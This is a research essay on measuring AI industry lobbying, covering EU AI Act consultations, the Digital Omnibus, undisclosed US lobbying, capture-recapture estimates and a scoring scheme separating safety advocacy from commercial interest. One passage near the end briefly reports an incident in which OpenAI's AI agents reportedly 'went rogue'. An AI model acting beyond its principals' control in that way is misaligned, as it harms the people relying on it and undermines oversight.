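### What business and civil society wanted from the AI Act

The Commission consulted the public on AI regulation from February to June 2020, about a year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses the responses to compare the preferences of business with those of other groups. Of the 1,216 responses, it excludes 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the remaining 505.

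The questionnaire asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Six were about concerns, for example that AI might endanger safety or lead to discrimination. Six others were about possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and the quality of training data. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six into a score, then used regression to estimate the typical score for each group.

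| Group | Responses in the sample | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules, and the differences in concern were statistically significant. But the gap between businesses and NGOs on requirements was only 0.54 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the average business still rated mandatory requirements above "important". Technology companies supported requirements about as strongly as other businesses (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

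The gap also depended on the country. The model predicts that business support for strict requirements scores about 4.4 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors and about 4.1 in those with the strongest. Tallberg and colleagues had expected this because companies in strong AI sectors have more to gain from permissive rules.

The small gap probably understates the disagreement. The Commission asked about broad principles, and a company could easily call human oversight very important when no draft law defined it. Many answers were also close to the maximum of 5, which left little room for groups to differ. The written comments show more conflict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed strict liability for AI, which would make companies pay for harm even if they were not at fault. PICUM, an NGO for undocumented migrants, wanted an external body, rather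 than the companies themselves, to check compliance.

Business preferences may also have changed after 2020. Tallberg and colleagues point out that, when the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. The same month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the draft. A researcher who used only the 2020 scores would conclude that business supported strict rules and miss what companies asked for once there was a draft to amend.

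### Reading thousands of submissions

Questions with numerical answers are quick to analyse, but most consultation responses are free text. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) present a tool that uses a language model to find the topics in each response. They tested it on 4,322 responses to the Commission's 2025 call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. About 94% were short texts typed into the website's form, and the rest had longer documents attached.

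The tool first converts attachments into text, removes page headers and other clutter, and splits the documents into paragraphs. A scoring formula selects the paragraphs with enough text to be worth analysing. The language model processes each of these separately, along with the short form responses, and assigns topics, either from a list of seven or new ones it generates. For each topic, it must copy at least one exact quotation from the text, and the researchers check that the quotation appears there. An online dashboard shows which types of organisation raised each topic, with the quotations behind every number.

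The model produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations, 99.1% of which matched the source. About 11% of the labels were new topics, such as age verification and the censorship of content by payment companies. The model gave these topics 1,458 different names, many of them near-duplicates, and the team merged the names into 224 topics.

The 99.1% figure means the quotations are almost always genuine, but a model could still copy a sentence perfectly and give it the wrong topic label. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic test of the labels to future work.

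To study AI lobbying, a researcher would have to give the tool a new list of topics. Like the topic models used on the AI Action Plan comments, the tool does not record which side each organisation took, so the researcher would also have to add a field for the requested change, with its own quotation, and test the results against human coding. Bertaglia and colleagues also found that the paragraph filter works poorly on tables and itemised recommendations, which is a serious weakness here because companies often put their requests in lists. The tool records every paragraph it skips, so the researcher can check whether any requests were lost.

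Earlier computer analyses of consultations on EU digital laws also could not show which passage supported a particular position. One by Fabiana Di Porto and colleagues, which Bertaglia and colleagues cite as the closest to their own, grouped 830 responses on the AI Act and two other laws by textual similarity. This could show which subjects came up together.

### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

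After the AI Act became law, lobbying shifted to how the EU would apply it. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the act. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports on an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting and lobbied the Commission to weaken the text.

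The structural advantages concern access. Testing whether companies weakened the text requires comparing its versions, which is possible because the Code went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025. A researcher can list the commitments that became weaker between drafts and check who had asked for each change. The Commission's meeting lists are less useful here because independent experts wrote the drafts, and the lists cover only meetings with the Commission's own people.

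The Digital Omnibus followed in November 2025 as two proposals, one mainly on the AI Act and one mainly on data protection. The most important change for AI was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Commission proposed to start them once standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2025), its presentation to national officials. The AI part took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules to those dates, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

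European as well as American AI companies wanted the delay. In a statement on the proposal, the European AI Forum, which represents European AI companies, welcomed the delay as a response to a long-standing demand and noted that its German member association had wanted a postponement of 12 to 15 months. The final law delays the duties by 16 months for the first group of systems and 12 months for the second.

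Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the omnibus with companies' lobbying papers, article by article. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of eight major changes closely match the positions of large technology companies. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the Commission's stated reasons and other possible sources.

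| Change in the omnibus | Who had asked for it | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | European AI Forum | Late technical standards and national authorities |
| Narrower definition of personal data | DigitalEurope, an industry association | A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice |
| "Legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data | CCIA, DigitalEurope | Opinions of the European Data Protection Board |
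| Right to refuse abusive requests for one's own data | Google, in a different form | A position paper by the German government |
| More automated decisions without human involvement | Mainly insurers | Unclear legal rules, according to the Commission |

Some matches are closer than others. DigitalEurope wanted the law to say that data without names are not personal data if the recipient cannot reasonably identify people, and the proposed text says almost exactly that. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse data requests that take "disproportionate effort". The omnibus would instead let them refuse if someone abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. Both versions would reduce the number of requests, but only Google's would let companies refuse a request made in good faith because it takes disproportionate effort. A strict coder would record Google's request as a partial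 match at most.

Because the comparison also starts from the Commission's text, it misses requests that failed, as with the AI Action Plan. Meta, for example, told the Irish government that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital laws, according to LobbyControl. The companies' own account is also worth checking, and the Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several associations to respond to the allegations in *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

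For the omnibus, the European Commission lists three public consultations, a call for evidence and a panel of small businesses, as well as the reality checks and implementation dialogues. After publishing the proposals, it took feedback until January 20, 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Highlights from the EU's Digital Simplification Package* (2025). The Commission told national officials that stakeholders had called for targeted amendments to the EU's data protection law, not a general reopening of it. Researchers can test that summary against the published responses, but not against what participants said in the closed workshops.

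The data protection part of the omnibus is not yet law, and its progress through the Council shows why the lack of records there matters. In early 2026 a group of member states under Cyprus's presidency tried to reverse some of the Commission's proposals, which prompted the Meta lobbyist's email to the Danish official. By late October, the Council under Ireland's presidency had agreed, with German support, a position that restored many of those proposals. Duffy attributes the change to a massive lobbying campaign. The change of presidency and the German government's own plans for weaker rules on AI training data could also explain it. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing who met which government between March and October, and when each government changed its view.

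### Comparing lobby documents with members' speeches

Suresh and colleagues automated this kind of text comparison for the whole Parliament, using documents from the 2014–2019 term to look for members and lobbying organisations that share views.

They downloaded 766,437 documents from the websites of associations, trade unions and NGOs in the Transparency Register, kept only those in English, and trained a classifier to pick out position papers. Of the documents it chose, 95% were position papers, but it found only 39% of the position papers in a test sample. This left 48,970 papers from 2,558 organisations. A language model summarised each paper in a few sentences. It also summarised members' speeches in the full Parliament and rewrote 88,853 amendments as sentences that a lobbyist who wanted the change might write.

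Software then converted each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A member and an organisation got a high score if any of the member's texts closely resembled any of the organisation's papers. Texts with opposing positions can still score as similar. For example, a speech supporting the Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers to the United States, scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity with a position paper opposing it. A second model therefore removed pairs that were more likely to contradict each other than to agree.

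No list of true links exists, so Suresh and colleagues instead tested the scores against retweets between members and organisations and against published meetings. The program scored a linked pair above an unlinked pair 76% of the time for retweets and 77% of the time for meetings, compared with 50% by chance. But simply multiplying the number of texts from each side reached up to 65% for retweets and 72% for meetings, so much of the signal comes from how active both sides are.

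The score ranks pairs fairly well, but at the threshold the researchers chose, only about one in 20 flagged pairs would have a retweet link. The program flagged 32.5% of pairs with a retweet link and 5% of those without one. With 8,754 linked pairs among roughly 1.1 million possible ones, it would flag about 2,800 linked pairs and 55,000 others. Many of the others may agree without having retweeted each other, but the test cannot measure how many. Suresh and colleagues published results only for groups of members and organisations, partly to avoid harming the reputations of individual members. Technology associations, for example, had more links to right-leaning groups.

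The method also leaves out individual companies, because they rarely publish their own position papers, so Google and Meta would appear only through their associations. A study of the AI Act could add companies' consultation submissions, which are public, and use amendments as well as speeches. Amendments were slightly better than speeches at identifying the most likely meeting links, perhaps because they are less visible to the public.

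Suresh and colleagues define a link as a convergence of views and warn against reading it as influence. The program also does not use dates, so anyone using it to look for influence on the AI Act would have to check who took the position first, as with hearing transcripts.

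## Estimating what the records leave out

Every measure so far relies on what organisations reported or institutions published. Companies also shape AI law in ways that leave no such record, most of them legal. Researchers cannot count this activity directly, but they can work out which kinds are missing and sometimes estimate how much.

### Routes that need no report

Issue bundling and hidden election donors obscure money that appears somewhere in the filings, but the routes below may leave no entry in US federal lobbying reports.

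| Route | Why it escapes | Where it may leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying below the time threshold | The person is not legally a lobbyist | The client's total, if it files a report |
| Strategic advice | The adviser never contacts an official | Job titles and biographies |
| Advertising | The law exempts material aimed at the public | The ads, and totals that use the tax definitions |
| Funded research and think tanks | A grant is not a contact with an official | Funding statements in papers |
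| Former officials' contacts | They register only if they pass the same tests as anyone else | Career histories |
| Dinners and advisory roles | A few conversations rarely reach the time threshold, and work on federal advisory committees is exempt | Guest and member lists |
| Informal White House access | Executives who talk to the president are rarely lobbyists in law | Press reports and some donation reports |

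Under the time threshold, an executive who works 500 hours for a company in three months can spend 99 of them, more than 12 working days, on lobbying without counting as a lobbyist. If nobody else at the company counts as one either, the company files nothing.

An adviser who tells a client which senators to approach does not have to register if other people make the calls. *Lobbying Without a Trace* (Roll Call, 2013) reported on a study by the Center for Responsive Politics, the group behind OpenSecrets, that attributed much of a decline in reported lobbying to former lobbyists moving into advisory jobs. A fall in the number of registered AI lobbyists could therefore reflect changes in job titles.

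The U.S. Senate's copy of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts. Some, such as testimony and comments on draft rules, leave public records elsewhere, but others do not. If a congressional aide asks a developer for specific information about its models, the developer's written answer is not a lobbying contact.

Advertising can cost nearly as much as lobbying. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed to a trade association's $25 million campaign about beneficial uses of AI, almost as much as Meta spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

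Companies can also support experts who already agree with them, through professorships, advisory boards or payments that free academics from teaching. The experts' views may be sincere, but the money gives them more time and visibility. Companies also fund some technical staff in Congress. A current or former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation, which could mean better law, industry influence or both.

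Two of the experts independently cited Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI startup Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Another noted that a former top aide to Chuck Schumer had become a Microsoft policy executive, and that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide's connection to Schumer may have helped, but Microsoft's importance in AI is also a plausible explanation for the second representative.

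Dinners are hard to classify. A conversation about a bill over dinner can legally count as a lobbying contact, but a guest who does little other lobbying need not register. One expert described dinners that pushed the limits on gifts to officials as far as possible. Another mentioned benefits such as speaking invitations, which fall below the thresholds in ethics rules.

White House staff are covered officials, so the disclosure law applies to lobbying them. The records can still be incomplete, because not everyone who lobbies them has to report it and companies interpret the rules on donations differently. Registered lobbyists must disclose gifts to organisations that a covered official finances, controls or designates. Campaign for Accountability's *Watchdog Calls on Congress to Clarify Lobbying Disclosure Rules* (2026) alleges that Apple, Meta and Lockheed Martin omitted from their reports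 large donations to groups closely tied to President Trump. One of the groups is raising money for a White House ballroom, and the watchdog says Trump promised that group's donors personal meetings. Some other companies did report their donations to it. The watchdog has asked Congress's filing offices to clarify the rule, so the omissions may not be violations.

### What experts and news articles add

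Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited additions and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the six channels that came up in the most interviews.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example | Coverage in lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race | The topic at most, if a registered lobbyist makes the argument |
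| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and social events | Partial |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories | None |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data | None |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to prominent executives | None |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles | None |

Advocacy accounts for 13 of the 61 mentions in the table, about a fifth. This fraction doesn't measure how much industry influence lobbying reports cover, because a channel that every expert mentions may have little effect on the law. The interviews also cast doubt on the public positions that researchers collect. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

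The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues found experts through directories, web searches and personal referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Only two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, and four were with experts at EU or UK organisations. Showing people a list of channels may also have prompted them to name those channels.

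Wei and colleagues defend the method by noting that most information about industry influence is not public and that influence is hard to quantify. Anonymity let the experts speak more freely. The sample was small, but few people worked on AI policy at the time, and in other interview studies new interviews added little once samples reached this size or even a smaller one. The team also compared the answers with news reports and other public sources. The interviews are good evidence that a channel of influence exists, but weak evidence about which channels matter most. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

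Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news coverage instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 articles. They picked 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits.

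The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most frequent kints were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which means ignoring or stretching existing rules on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The most common argument against regulation, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that it stifles innovation. Of the 27 mechanisms, only lobbying, political contributions and the revolving door between government and industry would normally appear in US lobbying or election filings. The revolving door appears only when the former official registers as a lobbyist.

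The choice of articles strongly affected these results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. News reports quote public statements much more often than they describe private meetings, so a study of news will tend to find a lot of narrative and little lobbying.

Evasion of existing law also fits poorly with defining influence as a change in a policy outcome, because a company that ignores a privacy law has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues include evasion because they think repeated violations without consequences can leave companies unregulated in practice. This concern about enforcement is reasonable, but a study of legislation should count evasion separately.

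Two people coded each article independently. Their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. Birhane and colleagues treat this discussion as part of the method because it exposed missed evidence and misunderstood definitions. But another pair of coders could have reached a different consensus, so the figure of 249 is less precise than it looks.

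Birhane and colleagues chose Reuters because an analysis of 11,520 news sites had rated it the most reliable. They acknowledge that their sample may be biased and say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team also rules out a causal conclusion. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what their counts can establish.

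Both studies rank attempts to shape the debate above direct lobbying. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because outside experts and reporters both see public arguments more easily than private meetings. Together, the studies show that lobbying records miss several kinds of influence, but they cannot show what percentage of influence is missing.

### What official audits check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, reviews a sample of lobbying reports every year. For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), auditors asked the filers of 101 quarterly reports for documents supporting what they had reported.

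GAO estimates that 94% of filers could document their income or expenses, and that 80% could document the work of every lobbyist they named. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' former government jobs, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. GAO's summary page for the audit states the 22% figure without the "may." Either way, a study that relies on these reports alone will probably undercount former officials.

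The 94% does not measure the share of lobbying that organisations report, because the law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered or to check whether the reports cover all lobbying. The audit also tests the broad issue codes rather than the free-text descriptions where AI lobbying appears, so a filer could leave AI out of the description and still have accurate codes.

Enforcement mainly concerns people who have already registered. Congress's filing offices sent prosecutors 12,391 cases of missing reports for the years 2016 to 2025, and filers had submitted the reports in about 46% of those cases by December 2025. Officials told GAO of no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025. GAO also found that its estimates for earlier years had understated compliance on some items by up to 11 percentage points, so the corrected figures are better for studying trends.

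### Estimates of unregistered lobbyists

One way to find missing lobbyists is to start with a list that does not depend on registration. The political scientist Timothy LaPira and his students searched online for information about a random sample of people in a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists*, a set of slides, gives the results for 2012. Of the 367 people in the sample, 285 turned out to be lobbyists.

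| Status in 2012 | People in the sample | Share | Scaled to the whole directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and active | 136 | 47.7% | 11,850 |
| Registered but inactive | 52 | 18.2% | 4,531 |
| Not registered | 97 | 34.0% | 8,452 |

The true number of registered lobbyists was 12,389, so the estimate was within 5% on the only figure the researchers could check. LaPira concludes that there was about one undisclosed lobbyist for every disclosed one. But the directory may include people who influence policy without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist, so the undisclosed lobbyists were not necessarily all breaking the law.

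LaPira also estimates that organisations spent $6.7 billion on lobbying that year, compared with the $3.3 billion they disclosed. The estimate assumes that each undisclosed lobbyist accounted for as much spending as a disclosed one, about $268,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because people below the time threshold may do less lobbying and some of their costs are already in their clients' reports.

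Other estimates differ because they count different people. In the Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016), the political scientist James Thurber estimates that around 100,000 people work in lobbying and advocacy in Washington, about four times LaPira's figure.

The economist Rocco d'Este and two colleagues studied only former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms without registering. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20% after these officials joined, about as much as when a firm hired a typical registered lobbyist. That is hard to explain if the officials spent less than 20% of their time lobbying. The researchers valued the officials' contribution at $149 million. Because this estimate is based on the firms' lobbying revenue, the money is probably already in the reports, with only the names missing, and adding it to reported spending would probably count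 it twice. One of the colleagues, Mirko Draca (2023), notes that the data leave out organisations without a lobbying practice, such as think tanks.

None of these estimates is specific to AI. Applying LaPira's 2012 ratio to the 3,570 AI lobbyists that Tanglis and O'Grady found in 2025 gives about 7,500 in total, but this assumes that AI lobbyists now register at the same rate as all lobbyists did in 2012. Many new clients have started lobbying on AI since then, and nobody has tested whether their lobbyists register more or less often.

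### Predicting lobbying from a bill's text

In *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020), Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma trained software to recognise lobbied bills by their wording. They used about 54,000 US bills with reported lobbying and about 48,500 without. The software classified 78% of the test bills correctly, and about 88% when the lobbied group included only bills with at least 50 lobbying records.

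Slobozhan and colleagues then applied a version of the software to 81,998 bills with no reported lobbying. Among the more recent bills, it estimated at least a 50% probability of lobbying for almost half, and a probability above 90% for almost 10%. The researchers suggest that organisations may have failed to report some lobbying, or that legislators may have written bills that resemble lobbied ones without any lobbyist being involved.

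The second explanation could account for much of the result. The software relied partly on subject matter and sponsors' names, so it can classify an energy bill as lobbied just because organisations lobby on many energy bills. The training data also label every bill without a report as not lobbied, which is the assumption the method is meant to test. Slobozhan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the legal penalties for failing to report, but they also cite more than 14,000 violations since 1995.

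Timing is another problem. Slobozhan and colleagues' list of the 25 most suspicious bills includes the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have required companies to assess their automated decision systems. Senators introduced it in April 2019, but the researchers had collected their lobbying data by January, so no report in the data could have mentioned the bill. They acknowledge that reporting delays may explain some cases.

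Even fairly accurate software produces many false alarms when unreported lobbying is rare. Suppose organisations secretly lobbied on 100 of 1,000 bills, and the software correctly classifies 78% of those bills and 78% of the rest. It would flag 78 of the lobbied bills and 198 of the other 900, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. The method is more useful for choosing which bills to investigate than for estimating how much lobbying is missing.

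### Combining two incomplete lists

Checking a lobbying register against a list of people in contact with officials can reveal gaps in the register. For The Nation's *Where Have All the Lobbyists Gone?*, a reporter looked up a few such people in the federal database and couldn't find most of them. Researchers could do the same for AI with the public guest list of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. A missing name is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation, because the person may not spend enough time lobbying to have to register.

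Researchers can also use two overlapping lists to estimate how many organisations appear on neither. In an invented example, 120 organisations report lobbying on a state AI bill. A researcher obtains the negotiators' calendars through records requests and finds meetings about the bill with 80 organisations. After the researcher merges different spellings and removes visitors who were not lobbying, 48 organisations appear in both sources.

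The two sources contain 152 different organisations, so the true total is at least 152. The register includes 48 of the 80 organisations in the calendars, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all organisations that lobbied on the bill, the true total is the register's 120 organisations divided by 0.6, or 200, and 48 organisations are missing from both sources. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The usual formula for random variation gives a 95% range of about 172 to 226.

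That range is too narrow if some organisations are more likely than others to appear in both sources. Large companies may be more likely both to register and to get meetings, so the researcher repeats the calculation separately for each size group.

| Organisations | In the register | In the calendars | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 54 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Small | 66 | 40 | 12 | 220 |
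| Sum | 120 | 80 | 48 | 280 |

The register covers 90% of the large organisations in the calendars but only 30% of the small ones. Estimating the two groups separately raises the total from 200 to 280. The estimate for small organisations depends on 12 matches, so chance could move it by about 80 in either direction. The researcher could reasonably report a minimum of 152 and a best range of 200 to 280, with a warning that the upper end is uncertain.

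Missed matches can make the estimate too high instead. If the researcher misses eight matches because the organisations' names differ between the sources, the overlap falls to 40 and the simple estimate rises from 200 to 240. The sources must also cover the same bill and period, since an organisation that joined the debate after the calendars end could not appear in both.

The method fails when an organisation must be on one list to appear on the other. In the EU, everyone on a commissioner's meeting list should already be in the Transparency Register, because registration comes first. If all 80 organisations in the example had been in the register, the estimate would have been 120, implying that none were missing, even if many others had lobbied national ministers in private. Organisations that only buy advertising or fund research would appear in neither source, so the overlap can't be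 used to count them.

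## Separating safety advocacy from commercial interest

Even a complete list of everyone who lobbied on an AI bill would not show why they wanted to change it. As a shortcut, many counts divide clients into corporate and non-corporate, as Tanglis and O'Grady do. In AI policy, it is often wrong to assume that corporate clients want profit or that the others serve the public, but readers can easily make both assumptions.

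### Why the corporate and non-profit split fails

A company may support strict rules because they would hurt its competitors more. Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25% for a startup with $20 million. If the startup leaves the market, the large company gains overall if the customers it picks up bring in more than $5 million a year in profit. The effect depends on which developers the law covers. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it does little to keep small startups out.

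Non-profits can also speak for companies. AI Progress is legally a non-profit, but its eight members are all AI companies. Other non-profits depend on donors who own shares in an AI developer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is a major donor to AI safety groups. Worry about AI risk could explain both the investment and the donations, but rules that favour cautious developers could also raise the value of his shares.

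In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of overlap "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from the bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave legislators a respectable reason for the law, so the bootleggers did not have to argue for it in public.

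The bootleggers' profits do not show that the ban was a bad law, because the Baptists may have been right about Sunday drinking. Opposition to regulation can also have both sincere and commercial supporters. Leading the Future said at its launch that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", according to Fortune (2025). Many people sincerely want innovation, and the group's donors have money in the companies that would benefit. A single AI organisation can have both motives if its staff fear a catastrophe and its business would gain from the rules they want.

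### Scoring who pays and what they ask for

A better method scores funding and requests separately and leaves motive out of the scoring. The funding score runs from 0 to 3.

| Funding score | Who pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | No known money from companies the rules would affect, or from people with a stake in them |
| 1 | Some known money from them, but less than half |
| 2 | Most of the known money |
| 3 | The actor is such a company, or an association that speaks for them |

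The request score applies to one named provision at a time. An actor gets −2 for asking to remove the provision, −1 for asking to weaken or narrow it, 0 for asking to keep it as it is, and +1 for asking to extend it or add a new duty. If a statement names no provision, the researcher leaves the score blank instead of entering 0, because asking to keep a provision is a position.

Request scores should never be averaged across provisions. A developer that asks for compulsory testing (+1) and for narrower liability when its models cause harm (−1) would average 0, the same as a group that wants no change. Both scores also need dates, because funding changes. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, launched with money from large technology companies and later stopped taking it, so its funding score depends on the year.

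### Applying the scales

Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). Its affiliate Build American AI has run advertisements asking Congress to set a national standard instead of letting states write their own rules. Leading the Future's candidates include Andy Barr of Kentucky, who supports preemption, and Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, who oppose "heavy-handed" regulation on their campaign websites.

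Public First Action opposes federal preemption laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt". Koltai describes Public First Action as calling for AI safety regulations and guardrails, and Sledge reports that Public First says it supports tighter regulation than its rival. These statements indicate general support for regulation but don't specify any legal requirement.

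The table adds TechNet, a trade association whose proposals on Colorado's AI Act are discussed in an earlier section, and the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle as well as non-profits and government bodies. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes the alliance's request for "discrete open-source exceptions" throughout SB 1047. In Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, the AI Now Institute, the independent group, calls for testing before release, strong antitrust enforcement and the defeat of a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

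| Actor | Funding | Provision | Request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 2 | State AI laws | Replace with one national standard | −2 |
| Leading the Future | 2 | Federal duties on developers | A "strong, responsible" framework | Blank |
| Public First Action | 2 | State AI laws | Keep | 0 |
| Public First Action | 2 | Federal duties on developers | Safety regulations and guardrails | Blank |
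| TechNet | 3 | Definition of algorithmic discrimination in Colorado | Narrow | −1 |
| AI Alliance | 2 or 3 | SB 1047's duties for open models | Add exceptions | −1 |
| AI Now Institute | 0 | State AI laws | Keep | 0 |
| AI Now Institute | 0 | Testing before release | Require | +1 |

The two networks have the same funding score but take opposite positions on state laws. Campaign Legal Center includes gifts from both networks' donors in its total of more than $180 million from "Big AI". That total is useful for showing how much of the election money came from people with a stake in AI, but it doesn't show which positions the money supported.

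Public First Action and the AI Now Institute make the same request on state laws but have very different funding, which fits the Baptists and bootleggers pattern. Their agreement does not show that Anthropic is the bootlegger, or that the AI Now Institute is serving Anthropic's interests, since the institute wants antitrust rules that would limit the power of large AI companies.

Both networks say they want federal rules, but neither statement includes a duty that a developer would have to meet. A legislator could not tell from the statements whether both networks would support the same bill.

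### Does the position cost the actor money?

A request that would cost an actor money is better evidence of sincerity than one that would save it money. The researcher has to estimate how much a provision would add to what the actor already spends. Suppose a bill requires outside audits at $4 million a year. Developer A already pays $3.5 million for similar audits, and Developer B pays nothing. The bill would cost A $500,000 and B $4 million, so A's support is weak evidence that it cares about safety. If the bill also delayed every new model by a month, A would lose a month of sales, and its support would be stronger evidence.

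Leading the Future's position on preemption fits its donors' financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and a single standard would probably cut compliance costs for the companies it has backed. Public First's position would leave Anthropic paying to comply with the laws of many states. But a large company can afford this more easily than a startup can, so the position could still help Anthropic against smaller rivals.

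Some provisions, such as exemptions for small developers, help more than others to distinguish safety advocacy from commercial interest. A company that wants to burden its small rivals should oppose such an exemption, while one that worries only about the most powerful models has no reason to. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which concentrates on the largest developers, is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to burden startups. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large competitors that had done less to prepare for the law.

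Donating to a political group does not count as a costly position. A $25 million gift shows that the donor cares a great deal about the result, but the motive could be profit, preventing disasters, or both.

### Does the position survive a change of interest?

An actor that holds the same position after its financial interests reverse probably believes in it. Researchers can look for this by comparing an actor's dated requests on the same provision before and after an event that could change those interests, such as a company losing its lead to a rival, a stock market listing, or a donor selling shares.

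OpenAI's positions on AI legislation changed in 2026, and the cause is hard to isolate. In July, Sam Altman told lawmakers he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) links the shift to an incident in which the company's AI agents went rogue. In September, OpenAI backed four California bills. Two create a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, and the others cover screening against AI-enabled biological threats and chatbot protections for children. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had not endorsed some of these bills before and reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities".

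The new capabilities gave OpenAI better evidence of danger, which is a good reason to change its mind. But the incident also damaged its reputation and made some regulation more likely, so supporting moderate rules became more attractive commercially. The timing of the endorsements also matters, because supporting a bill that is about to become law is easier than supporting it in committee, and the Star reported them a day after the governor had signed the two audit bills.

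Comparing OpenAI with other developers would help show why it began to support the bills. If companies that saw similar jumps in capability but had no public incident also began to support them, evidence of danger would be a better explanation than damage to OpenAI's reputation. If only OpenAI changed its position, the reverse would be true.

### Do two coders agree?

Two people should score every request independently, and the researcher should publish their agreement rate corrected for chance, because the raw rate can overstate how reliable the scoring is. Suppose they sort 100 requests into "stricter" and "looser" and agree on 85. If each put 80 requests in "stricter", they would agree on about 68 by chance. They therefore achieved 17 of the 32 possible agreements beyond chance, a score of 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

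Coders should score requests without seeing who made them. A coder who knows a letter came from Meta may read "flexible standards" as an attempt to weaken the rules, but may read the same words from a university as sensible design. A different person can score the funding from tax returns and election filings.

Coders are likely to disagree about groups like the AI Alliance. One could treat it as a trade association because large companies belong to it, while another could give weight to its non-profit members. Publishing both scores is more honest than making the coders agree on one.

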